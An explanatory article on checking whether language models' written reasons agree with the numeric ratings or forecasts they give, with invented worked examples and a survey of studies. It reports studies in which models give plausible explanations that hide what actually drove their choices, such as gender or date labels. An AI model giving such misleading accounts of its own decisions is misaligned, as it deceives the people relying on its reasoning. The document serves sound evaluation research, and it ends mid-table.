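# Checking whether a language model's explanation agrees with the numbers it reports

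## What is compared, and what agreement could show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question with a number, such as a rating, probability or score, and a written reason for it, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. People who collect thousands of these answers cannot read them all, so some use automatic rules to compare the number with the reason and count how often they agree. Whether a high count reflects well on the model depends on how it produced each part, which people cannot tell from the answer alone.

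Suppose a city asks a model to rate the flood risk of a riverside car park from 0 to 10, and the model replies, "8. The risk is slight, because the new embankment keeps the river out." A rating of 8 means the risk is high, which contradicts the explanation. A reader can see this without knowing how the model works.

Suppose the reply is "8. The risk is serious, because the site lies low and has flooded twice." Suppose also that the city had pasted its question into an old form that still carried a rating of 8 for a different site, and that the model would have answered 8 for any car park on that form. The reason would then fit the number but have played no part in producing it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which an arbitrary value shifted a model's estimate towards it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and have known about it in people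 since the 1970s.

The *numeric report* is the number a model gives as its answer. The *justification* is the text it gives as its reason, whether before or after the number.

### Where numbers come with reasons

Much of this material comes from models that grade work by people or by other models. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) compares models' essay scores, from 1 to 6, and their reasons for them with those of human raters. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to score several attributes of a mathematical explanation between 0 and 1 and write a sentence or two about each. On that scale 1 always means best, even for the attributes called Hallucination and Repetition, so anyone checking for agreement has to know that a 1 for Repetition matches a comment that the explanation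 has no repetition.

In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), models gave each pairing of a task with an occupation an "exposure" score between 0 and 1, for use in labour-market estimates, and wrote a short justification for each score. Another model then tagged 18,583 of these justifications. Those that cited human constraints or explicit limitations tended to accompany lower scores, even among scores for the same pairing. The scores and justifications therefore agreed on average, but this doesn't show what produced the scores.

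Forecasts have the same two parts, such as a probability that a central bank will cut rates by June and the arguments for it. So do simulated survey responses, where a model plays a person and reports that person's trust in government as 3 out of 5, with a reason. In the survey case, one might want to explain either the model's output or the human attitude it stands in for. Wang (2026) distinguishes the two in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, arguing that even an accurate account of the model's computation may not explain why people decide as they do. Wang would credit a model separately for predicting a choice, writing a sensible rationale and explaining the decision, because a system can do the first two well and fail at the last.

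### Consistent, plausible, faithful

*Consistency* is agreement between the things a model writes, here its numeric report and its justification. Judging it requires only the model's answer and the meaning of the scale.

Two other terms, *plausibility* and *faithfulness*, come from research on explaining AI systems. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction, which much later work follows, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

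Asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could do it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

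Consistency differs from both plausibility and faithfulness. "8. The risk is extreme, because the car park has blue railings" is consistent but implausible. The sentence about the new embankment is plausible on its own but inconsistent with the 8 in front of it. Accuracy is also separate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully explain the reasoning that led to it.

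Some papers use "faithful" differently. *QED* (2020), a framework for explanations in question answering, calls an explanation faithful only if changing it changes the output, and calls the rest "rationales". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that both reflects the model's answer-generating behaviour and is consistent with it.

Researchers also disagree about what the usual tests of faithfulness measure. These tests alter the input and check how the answer and the explanation change. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that they measure only self-consistency, because none of them examines the inside of the model. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) replies that if changing an input changes the answer, the test has shown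 that the model's process depends on that input. The reply seems right, but it applies only to tests that alter the input. Comparing a number with the text beside it does not, so on either view it measures consistency.

### Before or after the number

Siegel and colleagues also distinguish two senses of faithfulness. A justification has *explanatory* faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It has *causal* faithfulness if the answer also depended on the justification.

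Only a text that comes before the number can be causally faithful, and the reason lies in how these models write. A model produces its answer in small pieces and picks each piece on the basis of the prompt and whatever it has already written. Call the prompt *x*, the number *n* and the text *t*, and read the upright bar as "given". If the model writes the reason first, the probability of the whole answer is

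*P*(*t* | *x*) × *P*(*n* | *x*, *t*)

and if it writes the number first, the probability is

*P*(*n* | *x*) × *P*(*t* | *x*, *n*).

When the number comes first, the model draws it from *P*(*n* | *x*), where *t* does not appear. No change to the later text could have altered it. (Mathematically one can split any joint probability either way, so number and text may be correlated in both cases. The order of writing is what decides which of them can influence the other.)

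It is easy to lose track of whether the explanation or the score comes first. A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) for scoring dialogues from 1 to 5 tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but requires the output to contain only the score followed by the rationale. Unless the model reasons out of sight first, the rationale that the score is supposed to be based on does not exist when the model writes the score.

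Many current models reason before they give the visible answer, and that reasoning can affect the number. A justification printed after the number can then be faithful in the explanatory sense, if it repeats the reasoning accurately. The request for a reason can also affect the answer, since it is part of *x*. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), more than half of the reasoning models made stable choices between risky options whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation, but the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed significantly when it asked for a mathematical one.

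A model that gives its number first can fit its reason to whatever number is already there. *TRACE* (2025) illustrates this especially clearly because it uses separate models for the two tasks. One scores how reliable a statement is, and the other receives the score and writes bullet points supporting it. When the researchers altered the score, the bullet points matched the altered score in 89% of cases. The researchers considered this a success because they wanted the text to follow the score. The result also shows that texts and numbers can agree at a high rate even when the texts cannot have produced the numbers.

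Some developers put the score before the rationale so that the two will agree. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes an essay scorer that its developers tested in both orders. The rationales were better when the score came first, including on "accuracy", which there means how correctly the rationale justifies the assigned score. The developers explain this by saying that an early score anchors the text to a concrete decision. That is probably right, and it means they gained consistency by giving up any chance of causal faithfulness. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) goes further, with a prompt that gives the model an essay's correct level and forbids it to question that level while writing the justification.

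People also sometimes justify choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 participants to choose the better of two AI responses, then on some trials showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. Language models made this mistake less often when their earlier reasoning stayed in view, and nine of fifteen accepted a false account of their choice at most 1.5% of the time. When only the choice was in view, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

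When a model gives its reason before its number, the reason can influence the number, but this is not guaranteed. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that both people and models changed their plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, after reading arguments for or against an answer. But a model may be able to answer without using its own written reasoning, in which case the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Siegel and colleagues compared the two orders on classification tasks, measuring how closely an explanation's mention of an inserted word tracked that word's effect on the answer. For the largest Llama 2 model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.41 with the answer first and 0.30 with the explanation first. On a common-sense task, the correlation was higher with the explanation first, at 0.24 compared with 0.17. They add that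 even if the answer depended on the explanation, readers could still misunderstand the explanation, since a model might come to use words in a way that human readers do not.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tries to force a judge model's score to depend on its notes. The model first collects short notes with quotations from the source. The procedure then locks the notes against editing, and the model must score from them alone.

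### The four combinations

Consistency and faithfulness can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. Here is the car park example again, with an invented account of how the number was actually produced. "Faithful" here has the explanatory sense.

| Answer | What produced the number | Consistent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8. The risk is serious, because the site lies low and has flooded twice." | The low site and the two floods | Yes | Yes |
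| "8. The risk is serious, because the site lies low and has flooded twice." | The 8 left on the form | Yes | No |
| "8. The embankment is new, the drains are clear and the pumps work. The site does lie below the river." | All four facts, with the low site outweighing the rest | No | Yes |
| "8. The risk is slight, because the new embankment keeps the river out." | The 8 left on the form | No | No |

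The top two answers are identical, so no tool that uses only the answer can tell them apart. People can see the second column only in invented examples.

Consistent but unfaithful answers are well documented. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It picked the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When they swapped only the genders, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender, but each supported the choice it came with, so they would have passed a check for agreement. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models that judge pairs of texts. When they swapped two made-up date labels, 1950 and 2025, on pieces of creative writing, the rate at which Claude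 3 Haiku chose the first piece changed by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations acknowledged the dates.

Newer models do this as well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve. The inconsistency is visible only when the two answers are compared, because the first contains no contradiction.

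Matching reasons can still be informative. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that seeing a model's explanation helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, suggest how a model could give faithful explanations without any self-knowledge. If a problem has a single natural solution and the model is competent, the explanation that sounds right to a person may also be the true one. Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness would then tend to occur together. There is less reason to expect this when a model could reach the same number in several ways, as with most ratings and forecasts.

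The answer about the pumps is a hard case of the opposite kind. It lists what went into the rating but not how much each item weighed. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency a necessary but not sufficient condition of faithfulness, which, read strictly, would make this answer unfaithful. But they have in mind a model's outputs on specially designed inputs, not the balance of good and bad news in one paragraph. It seems fairer to call the justification incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses something. Adding "and that outweighs the rest" would remove the clash. A careful reader might supply those words unprompted, but a keyword rule, which looks for words that support a higher or lower number, may find three reassurances against one warning and record a mismatch.

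## How a keyword rule scores an answer

A keyword rule assigns a direction to both the justification and the number beside it, then checks whether the two directions match. The rule takes a few lines of code, but several choices in those lines affect the score.

In an invented example task, a model estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that more houses will sell in a town this year than last year. It then reads a local news report, gives a second estimate and writes a reason for the change.

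### The rule

Someone first has to write two lists of *directional keywords*, which are words taken as signs that a text argues for a higher or a lower number. For the housing task they might be:

- up: up, rise, raise, increase, grow, higher, stronger
- down: down, fall, drop, decline, decrease, lower, weaker

Other forms of these words, such as "rose" and "falling", also count. The text direction is *up* if the justification contains words from the first list only, and *down* if it contains words from the second only. If it contains words from both lists, the direction is *both* and the text is a *conflict case*. If it contains words from neither, the direction is *none* and the text is a *keyword-free case*.

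Researchers who study financial news have used such lists for years. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (2013) took its candidate words from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard, then dropped words such as "inflation" and "recession", which in finance name a thing rather than a direction. *Automatic Construction of Context-Aware Sentiment Lexicon in the Financial Domain* (2021) started from the same dictionary and ended with 20 up words and 11 down words, including "decelerate", "slower" and "weaken". It also added "award" by hand, which suits news about contracts but would not suit film reviews.

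For the number, let *y* be the model's answer and *y*₀ the *reference point*, the value from which a number counts as high or low. Let *t* be the width of the *neutral band* on either side of it. The number direction is

- up if *y* − *y*₀ > *t*
- down if *y* − *y*₀ < −*t*
- flat otherwise.

If the first estimate is 40, the second is 60 and *t* is 5, the number direction is up. A justification that reads "Sales should rise once the rail link opens" agrees with it.

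Flat numbers, conflict cases and keyword-free cases need a policy of their own, and the simplest is to leave them out. Write *n*(up, down) for the count of answers whose number went up and whose text points down, and likewise for the other pairs. Then the number of scored answers is

*S* = *n*(up, up) + *n*(up, down) + *n*(down, up) + *n*(down, down)

and the *agreement rate* is

(*n*(up, up) + *n*(down, down)) / *S*.

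*Coverage* is *S* divided by the number of all answers.

### Choosing the reference point

The obvious reference point for a revised forecast is the earlier estimate. A single forecast or rating has no earlier estimate, so the reference point has to be a baseline or the middle of the scale, and the choice between them can change whether the number counts as high or low.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to finish. About 75% of the trials did. Given each trial's full record, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an average forecast of 66%, which is above the scale's midpoint of 50 but below the base rate. Suppose a model answers 66 and writes that the trial is riskier than most. The number and text agree if 66 is compared with the base rate, but conflict if it is compared with 50. The base rate seems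 the better choice here, since "than most" compares the trial with other trials, but it only works if the model can roughly estimate how many trials finish.

Ratings have the same problem when a model scores nearly everything high. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score pairs of good answers from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.3 and 9.4. Measured against the midpoint of 5.5, an 8 from these models would count as high, even though it is low for them. A critique explaining what the answer lacked would then look like a mismatch.

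A seven-option survey question has a natural midpoint at 4, but a simulated respondent may not stay on one side of it. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examined common ways of making simulated respondents more varied, such as more random sampling and invented life stories. With these methods and one model, Qwen, the correlation between two answers from the same simulated respondent was only 33% to 59% of the human figure.

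### Choosing the neutral band

The rule has a neutral band because a small difference from the reference point may be due to random sampling. For example, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judging model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a criterion, with 0.5 as the cut-off between pass and fail. Over five runs on one dataset, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once. Every change occurred where the average probability was within 0.1 of the cut-off, so a neutral band extending 0.1 to either side would have covered them all.

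The easiest way to set *t* is to pick a fixed number of points, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is simple to state and to reproduce, but it treats all parts of the scale alike. A probability that goes from 2 to 7 has more than tripled, and the justification may well mention this, yet at *t* = 5 the number is flat. (It would be up if the rule asked for a change of at least 5 points instead of more than 5. Where a model favours multiples of five, this detail can affect many answers, so it belongs in any write-up.)

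Another option is to set *t* as a share of the scale, say 5%, so that one rule works for several scales. On a scale from 1 to 7 this is 0.3, so any whole step counts as a change. The larger problem is that models don't simply rescale their answers when the scale changes. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only the range of the rating scale moved 19.1% of texts into a different category at Qwen3.8 27B's lowest reasoning level and 22.0% at its highest. The same share of two scales may therefore mean different things, even for the same model.

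The third way is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. This has the best justification, since it measures the thing that the neutral band is supposed to absorb. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of *s* and follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96*s* of their average. When the reference point is fixed, such as the middle of the scale, *t* = 1.96*s* is therefore reasonable. When it is an earlier estimate by the same model, that estimate varies too. The difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, which gives

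*t* = 1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8*s*.

The value of *s* must be in points, but published figures on stability often use other units. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make each of 6,075 forecasts three times. About 96% of the variance was between different forecasts, and 4% was between repeats of the same forecast. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the standard deviation between repeats was about a fifth of the overall standard deviation. If the housing forecasts had the same split and an overall standard deviation of 10 points, *s* would be 2 and *t* about 5.5. If the overall standard deviation were 25 points, *s* would be 5 and *t* about 14.

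That study then averaged the three forecasts, which reduces the noise. The average doesn't suit a check for agreement, because the model wrote a separate justification for each forecast and none for the average.

Repeats have other limits. The formula assumes answers cluster around a typical value, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 in 85% of Fezzi's trials. A model like that may change its answer by 100 points or not at all. The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated essay scores to the researchers' choice of temperature. At a temperature of 0, one judge gave the same scores every time, which would make *t* zero. The repeats should at least use the same temperature as the answers the rule will score.

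No band width works well on short scales. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions with five or seven options to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. The median configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. A one-step difference could therefore easily be chance, but a band wide enough to exclude it covers three of the five or seven options.

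### Two hundred invented answers

Suppose the model revises its forecast for 200 towns. The counts below are invented. The columns show the text direction, and the rows show the number direction, first with a neutral band of 5 points and then with one of 10.

| Number direction | Text up | Text down | Both | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 5: up | 54 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| *t* = 5: down | 8 | 32 | 6 | 14 | 60 |
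| *t* = 5: flat | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| *t* = 10: up | 48 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 70 |
| *t* = 10: down | 5 | 29 | 5 | 11 | 50 |
| *t* = 10: flat | 21 | 16 | 9 | 34 | 80 |

At *t* = 5, the rule scores 54 + 9 + 8 + 32 = 103 answers, of which 86 agree, so the agreement rate is 83.5%. At *t* = 10, it scores 86 answers, of which 77 agree, so the rate is 89.5%. Both rates come from the same 200 answers, but if two research groups each published one of them, a reader might conclude that one group had the more consistent model. The drop in coverage from 51.5% to 43% would be a hint that the scoring differed.

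The wider band moves 30 answers into the flat row. The narrower band had included 17 of them in the score because their text had a clear direction. Nine of those 17 agreed (53%), which is far below the overall rate, so removing them from the score raises that rate.

Small revisions match their reasons only about half the time, which may be because they are mostly random. If so, leaving them out makes the score more accurate. But the model may instead be giving reasons that contradict its small revisions, and leaving them out would then hide a fault. The table is consistent with both explanations. Asking the questions again would help to decide between them, because a random revision would often change direction while the reason stayed much the same.

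Correcting for chance does not remove the difference. If number and text were unrelated, they would still agree in about 52% of the scored answers at either threshold, simply because of how many point each way. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. It goes from 0.65 at *t* = 5 to 0.78 at *t* = 10. It is safer to choose *t* before looking at the agreement rates and then to report the results for several values of it.

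### How the rule misreads text

So far we have assumed that the tool reads every text direction correctly. An *extraction error* is a misreading of the text by the tool, not a mismatch in the model's answer. Each of these invented sentences would cause one.

| Cause of the error | Sentence | Rule's result | What the sentence argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Sales are not likely to rise." | Up | Down |
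| Keyword about the cause | "Falling rates will bring buyers back." | Down | Up |
| Rejected counter-argument | "Agents warn of a decline, but they ignore all the new homes on sale." | Down | Up |
| Hypothetical | "Sales would rise if the bank cut rates, which it has ruled out." | Up | Down |
| Text repeated from the prompt | "The question is whether sales will rise. Too many buyers have pulled out." | Up | Down |
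| Substring match | "Lenders have cut the supply of mortgages." | Up, from the "up" in "supply" | Down |
| Specialist vocabulary | "More buyers can now afford a down payment." | Down | Up |

If a model never contradicted itself but the rule reversed the direction of one in six clear texts, the agreement rate would be about 83%, almost the same as in the housing table at *t* = 5.

Many of these problems came up in finance long before language models. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) counted words in 50,115 annual reports by American companies. It tested a widely used list of negative words from the Harvard dictionary and found that 73.8% of the list's matches were words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost" and "capital". The list also counted "vice" as negative, though in these reports the word is usually part of the title "vice-president".

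These errors can depend on the subject of the text. In one mining company's report for 1999, "mine" made up more than a quarter of all the supposedly negative words, and "cancer" ranked high in drug companies' reports. A keyword rule could similarly make a model look less consistent about mining than about farming when only the vocabulary differs. Loughran and McDonald made a new list of 2,337 negative words by examining how company reports use them. The proportion of words in a report that came from this list was related to how the company's share price moved after the report came out, but the proportion from the Harvard list was not. When they gave less weight to very common words, however, the two lists produced similar results.

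They handled negation by looking for "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" in the three words before a positive word. That would catch "not likely to rise" but miss "not at all likely to rise". They did this only for positive words because companies often write phrases like "did not benefit" and seldom write "not downgraded". But "prices will not fall" is an ordinary phrase in a forecast, so a rule for forecasts has to check for negation before both positive and negative words.

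Counting negations as pessimistic words is worse, because "no decline" then counts as two pessimistic words. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (Loughran and McDonald, 2015) found that "not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic words that Diction, a commercial program, counted in company reports.

Rules can also require words to occur together. Fezzi sorted the recorded reasons for stopping 434 cancer trials by keyword, and required "lack of" to appear with a word such as "efficacy" or "benefit" before counting it as a sign that the drug had failed. This excludes phrases like "lack of funding". The keywords could not classify the recorded reason for 21.4% of the trials.

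A keyword about the cause is harder to handle, because the rule has to identify what is rising or falling. "Falling rates will raise demand" contains a word from each list, so the housing rule would label it a conflict case, although its meaning is clear. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* addresses part of this problem by pairing directional words with financial terms, so that a falling profit counts as bad news and a falling loss as good news. A similar rule for forecasts would need a list of everything that might affect the outcome and the direction of each effect.

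Text repeated from the prompt is easier to remove. Loughran and McDonald left out tables and exhibits because they contain standard wording, such as the chief executive's certificate, which includes the words "untrue" and "fraud" in every company's report. A keyword rule could likewise skip any phrase in the justification that also appears in the prompt, though this would sometimes discard evidence the model quoted for good reason.

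Matching whole words solves the problem with "supply", but "rising" still does not match "rise". Stemming, which reduces words to a common root, makes them match but creates new errors. Loughran and McDonald point out that "odds" has a different meaning from "odd", even though stemming treats them as the same word. They listed the forms of each word by hand instead.

Hypotheticals and rejected arguments are still a problem, because no short list of nearby words identifies them reliably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Twelve models answered questions with a misleading hint, and Young took the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Young used 38 search patterns to check whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, counting no match as no acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the same texts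 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

Overall, the patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases and Claude in 69.7%, but the gaps were larger for some types of hint and went in both directions. For sycophancy hints, which push a model to go along with someone's opinion, the rates were 96.8% for the patterns and 53.9% for Claude, mostly because a text can mention an opinion without relying on it. For hints hidden in metadata, they were 59.8% for the patterns and 69.9% for Claude. Young doesn't treat either method as correct and recommends reporting a range of results from several methods.

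### Rules in published studies

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) evaluates the explanations that models give when they label a post as hateful or not. One check is a plain string match for a conclusion such as "text is hateful". Another hides the words that the explanation quotes from the post and measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that quotes the entire post gets 0, so a model can't score well by repeating its input. A third checks whether the explanation names a protected group. For a post that the model labels hateful, the explanation counts as consistent if it names such a group and the change in probability is at least a threshold τ.

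Hu and Lee tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9. Average scores fell steadily as τ rose, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same up to 0.3, the value they chose. In the housing example, a higher threshold raised the score instead. The results differ because Hu and Lee give answers that miss the threshold a score of 0, while the simple keyword rule leaves them out.

For posts labelled non-hateful, Hu and Lee's formula sets the quotation score to 1 minus the change in probability, so quoted words that make no difference score close to 1. But the consistency check passes only if this score is below τ, so the explanation fails. This seems to be the reverse of what they intended, since they write that a non-hateful label should generally lack such evidence.

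Like any keyword search, the string match can miss a conclusion that is worded differently from what it looks for. On the English datasets, almost every explanation passed, as expected when the prompt asks for a conclusion. On a Korean dataset, GPT-4o still scored 1.000, but LLaMA-8B scored 0.466. LLaMA-8B may have left out its conclusion in about half the cases, or worded it in ways that the search missed. Hu and Lee had people check the quotations and the protected groups, and found good agreement, but did not have them check the conclusions.

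A rule can also look for conflict within the text alone. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Models could wait up to 20 steps, and the researchers analysed 13,780 of the reasons models wrote just before giving in. They marked a reason as contradictory if it contained both a statement favouring waiting, such as "better to wait", and one favouring eating, such as "I'll eat".

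Few reasons met this test. The share was 0.43% in the quarter of texts with the fewest reasoning words per 100 words and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that more elaborate reasoning goes with more contradiction, though they call their rule minimal and the link a correlation. The link is weak (a rank correlation of 0.04), and part of it may come from the method, because the reasoning words include "but", "however" and "although", which writers use to set one consideration against another. "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now" contains a reasoning word and both kinds of statement, but the writer is only admitting that the choice is unwise.

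Word lists can come from a trained classifier instead of a person's judgement. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 sort texts into categories and explain its choices. For each text, simple classifiers trained on the same tasks supplied up to five supporting words, which counted most towards a category, and up to five opposing words, which counted most against it. On a dataset of short encyclopedia-style descriptions, explanations of correct answers mentioned 51.5% of the supporting words and 12.0% of the opposing ones. For wrong answers, the figures were 30.2% and 21.1%. The pattern was the same for news stories and film reviews, though weaker for the reviews.

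Patil names two limits of this method. It only matches keywords, so an explanation that makes the same point in other words gets no credit. The keywords also come from a separate classifier, so a match shows that the explanation uses words that are useful for the task, but not that DeepSeek-R1 used them to reach its answer.

The comparison between right and wrong answers may have a further problem. In Patil's description, words count as supporting or opposing according to the category that the classifier chose. When DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose a different category, a consistent explanation of that choice would tend to use words that count as opposing. Some of the gap could therefore come from the two models disagreeing about the category, even if each explanation fitted its answer.

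## Neutral numbers and texts without keywords

At *t* = 5, the rule scored 103 of the 200 housing forecasts and left out the other 97. In those 97, the forecast barely moved, or the text had either no keywords or keywords for both directions. Labeling them all "neutral" or "unclear" would group consistent answers with possible serious mismatches. The agreement rate for the same 200 answers ranges from 55.5% to 91.5%, depending on how a researcher treats these 97.

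### What the unclear answers could mean

In 30 of the 97 answers, the forecast was flat and the text counted as neutral. Five of these texts had keywords for both directions, as in "The rail link may raise demand, but wages are falling." Such mixed evidence fits a forecast that goes from 40 to 41. The other 25 had no keywords. A text such as "The article is about the town's football club" also fits an unchanged forecast, because there was no evidence to weigh. But a text without keywords can also contain a strong argument. If the model writes "Buyers are queuing round the block" and leaves its forecast at 40, the rule counts the answer as neutral, although a reader would find the unchanged forecast odd.

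In 20 answers, the forecast was flat but the text was one-sided. Suppose the forecast goes from 40 to 42 and the model writes, "The rail link should raise sales." The news may be good but minor, or the neutral band may be too wide. In other cases, the forecast may be too close to the end of the scale to move much, since 97 can rise by only 3 points. The text may also support the forecast itself rather than a change in it, as when the model answers 80 both times and writes that sales will rise. If none of this applies, the model has given a reason that did not affect its number.

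*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a study of whether GPT-4o keeps its attitudes consistent as people do, reports mismatches of this kind. In some answers, GPT-4o's description of Vladimir Putin fell between "somewhat bad" and "slightly bad", which are 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, but its rating was 3.5. With a reference point of 4 and a neutral band of half a point, the rating counts as neutral, but the description is clearly negative. The researchers thought the words were probably more reliable than the numbers, and reported results for each separately and for the two combined.

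In 32 answers, the forecast moved but the text had no keywords. If the forecast rose from 40 to 60, "Buyers are queuing round the block" agrees with the rise, but the keyword list is too short to catch it. "Two factories are closing" contradicts the rise, and the rule misses that too. "I have updated my forecast in light of the article" gives no reason for the change.

In the last 15 cases, the forecast moved and the text had keywords for both directions. "Wages are falling, but the rail link should raise demand by much more" is a good reason for a higher forecast, but "Sales could rise or fall" doesn't justify a 20-point move in either direction.

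### When the model itself chooses "neutral"

A neutral answer can be ambiguous even without a keyword rule. In NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, a model has to say whether someone's behaviour is acceptable by answering yes, no or neither. "Neither" is correct for 797 stories. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what the "neither" answer measures.

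The benchmark's neutral examples pair a story with a rule from a different culture, so "neither" was supposed to mean that the rule doesn't apply. The prompt doesn't include this definition. In one example, a guest greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about wearing neat clothes. A model could easily take "neither" to mean that the behaviour is borderline, and answer "yes" because thanking a host is obviously fine.

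Seven models recognised an average of 47% of the neutral stories when the prompt included the rule, but 4.8% when it gave only the name of a country. They could hardly have done well with only the country name, because the task was to recognise that a rule didn't apply, and the prompt didn't include the rule.

Adding a definition of "neither" to the prompt that included the rule raised the 47% to 80%. But a vaguer sentence, which only told models to choose "neither" if the case wasn't clearly a yes or a no, raised it to 66%. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from just telling models they could choose "neither". The definition also reduced accuracy on the yes and no stories by 13 percentage points.

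Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable. With the rule in the prompt, the two strongest models treated these as separate questions. The five smaller models answered that the rule didn't apply more often when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it, by 38 points on average, although it applied equally in both cases. Their answers about whether the rule applied therefore partly reflected whether the behaviour was acceptable.

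A flat forecast has the same problem, since it could mean that the news was balanced, that it was irrelevant or that the model couldn't tell. Before requesting the new forecast, the prompt could include a question about whether the article has any bearing on house sales. This extra question would distinguish balanced news from irrelevant news.

Singh and colleagues also searched two models' written reasons for keywords, in the version that gave only a country. GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes or no to 777 of the 797 neutral stories, and 22% of those texts contained a hedge. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered yes or no to all 797, and 8% of its texts contained a hedge. This difference may be mostly one of style, rather than a sign that GPT-5.6 more often recognised a doubtful case, because GPT-5.6 used softening language in 81% of all its answers in this version and Gemini in 17%. At most another 63% of Gemini's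 texts described a firm custom, so at least 20% contained neither kind of phrase. Singh and colleagues treat these counts only as a rough indication, which seems right.

### Four policies for the same answers

There are at least four reasonable ways to score the 200 housing forecasts.

The simplest approach is to exclude every unclear case, as the basic rule does. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge other models' work, similarly leaves out unparsable outputs when it reports how often judges' reasons match their wrong verdicts.

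A lenient policy counts an answer as consistent unless the number and text openly point in opposite directions. A strict policy requires a match in every case: up with up, down with down, and a flat number with a text that has no keywords. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is similarly strict in its instructions for a checking model, which count an explanation as inconsistent if it is too vague to support its verdict. The fourth policy ignores flat numbers and requires a match for all others.

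The last column of the table shows what would happen if the model gave the same 200 forecasts but never used a keyword.

| Policy | Answers that agree | Agreement rate | Rate if no text had a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude unclear cases | 86 of 103 | 83.5% | None, as nothing is scored |
| Accept all but open contradictions | 183 of 200 | 91.5% | 100% |
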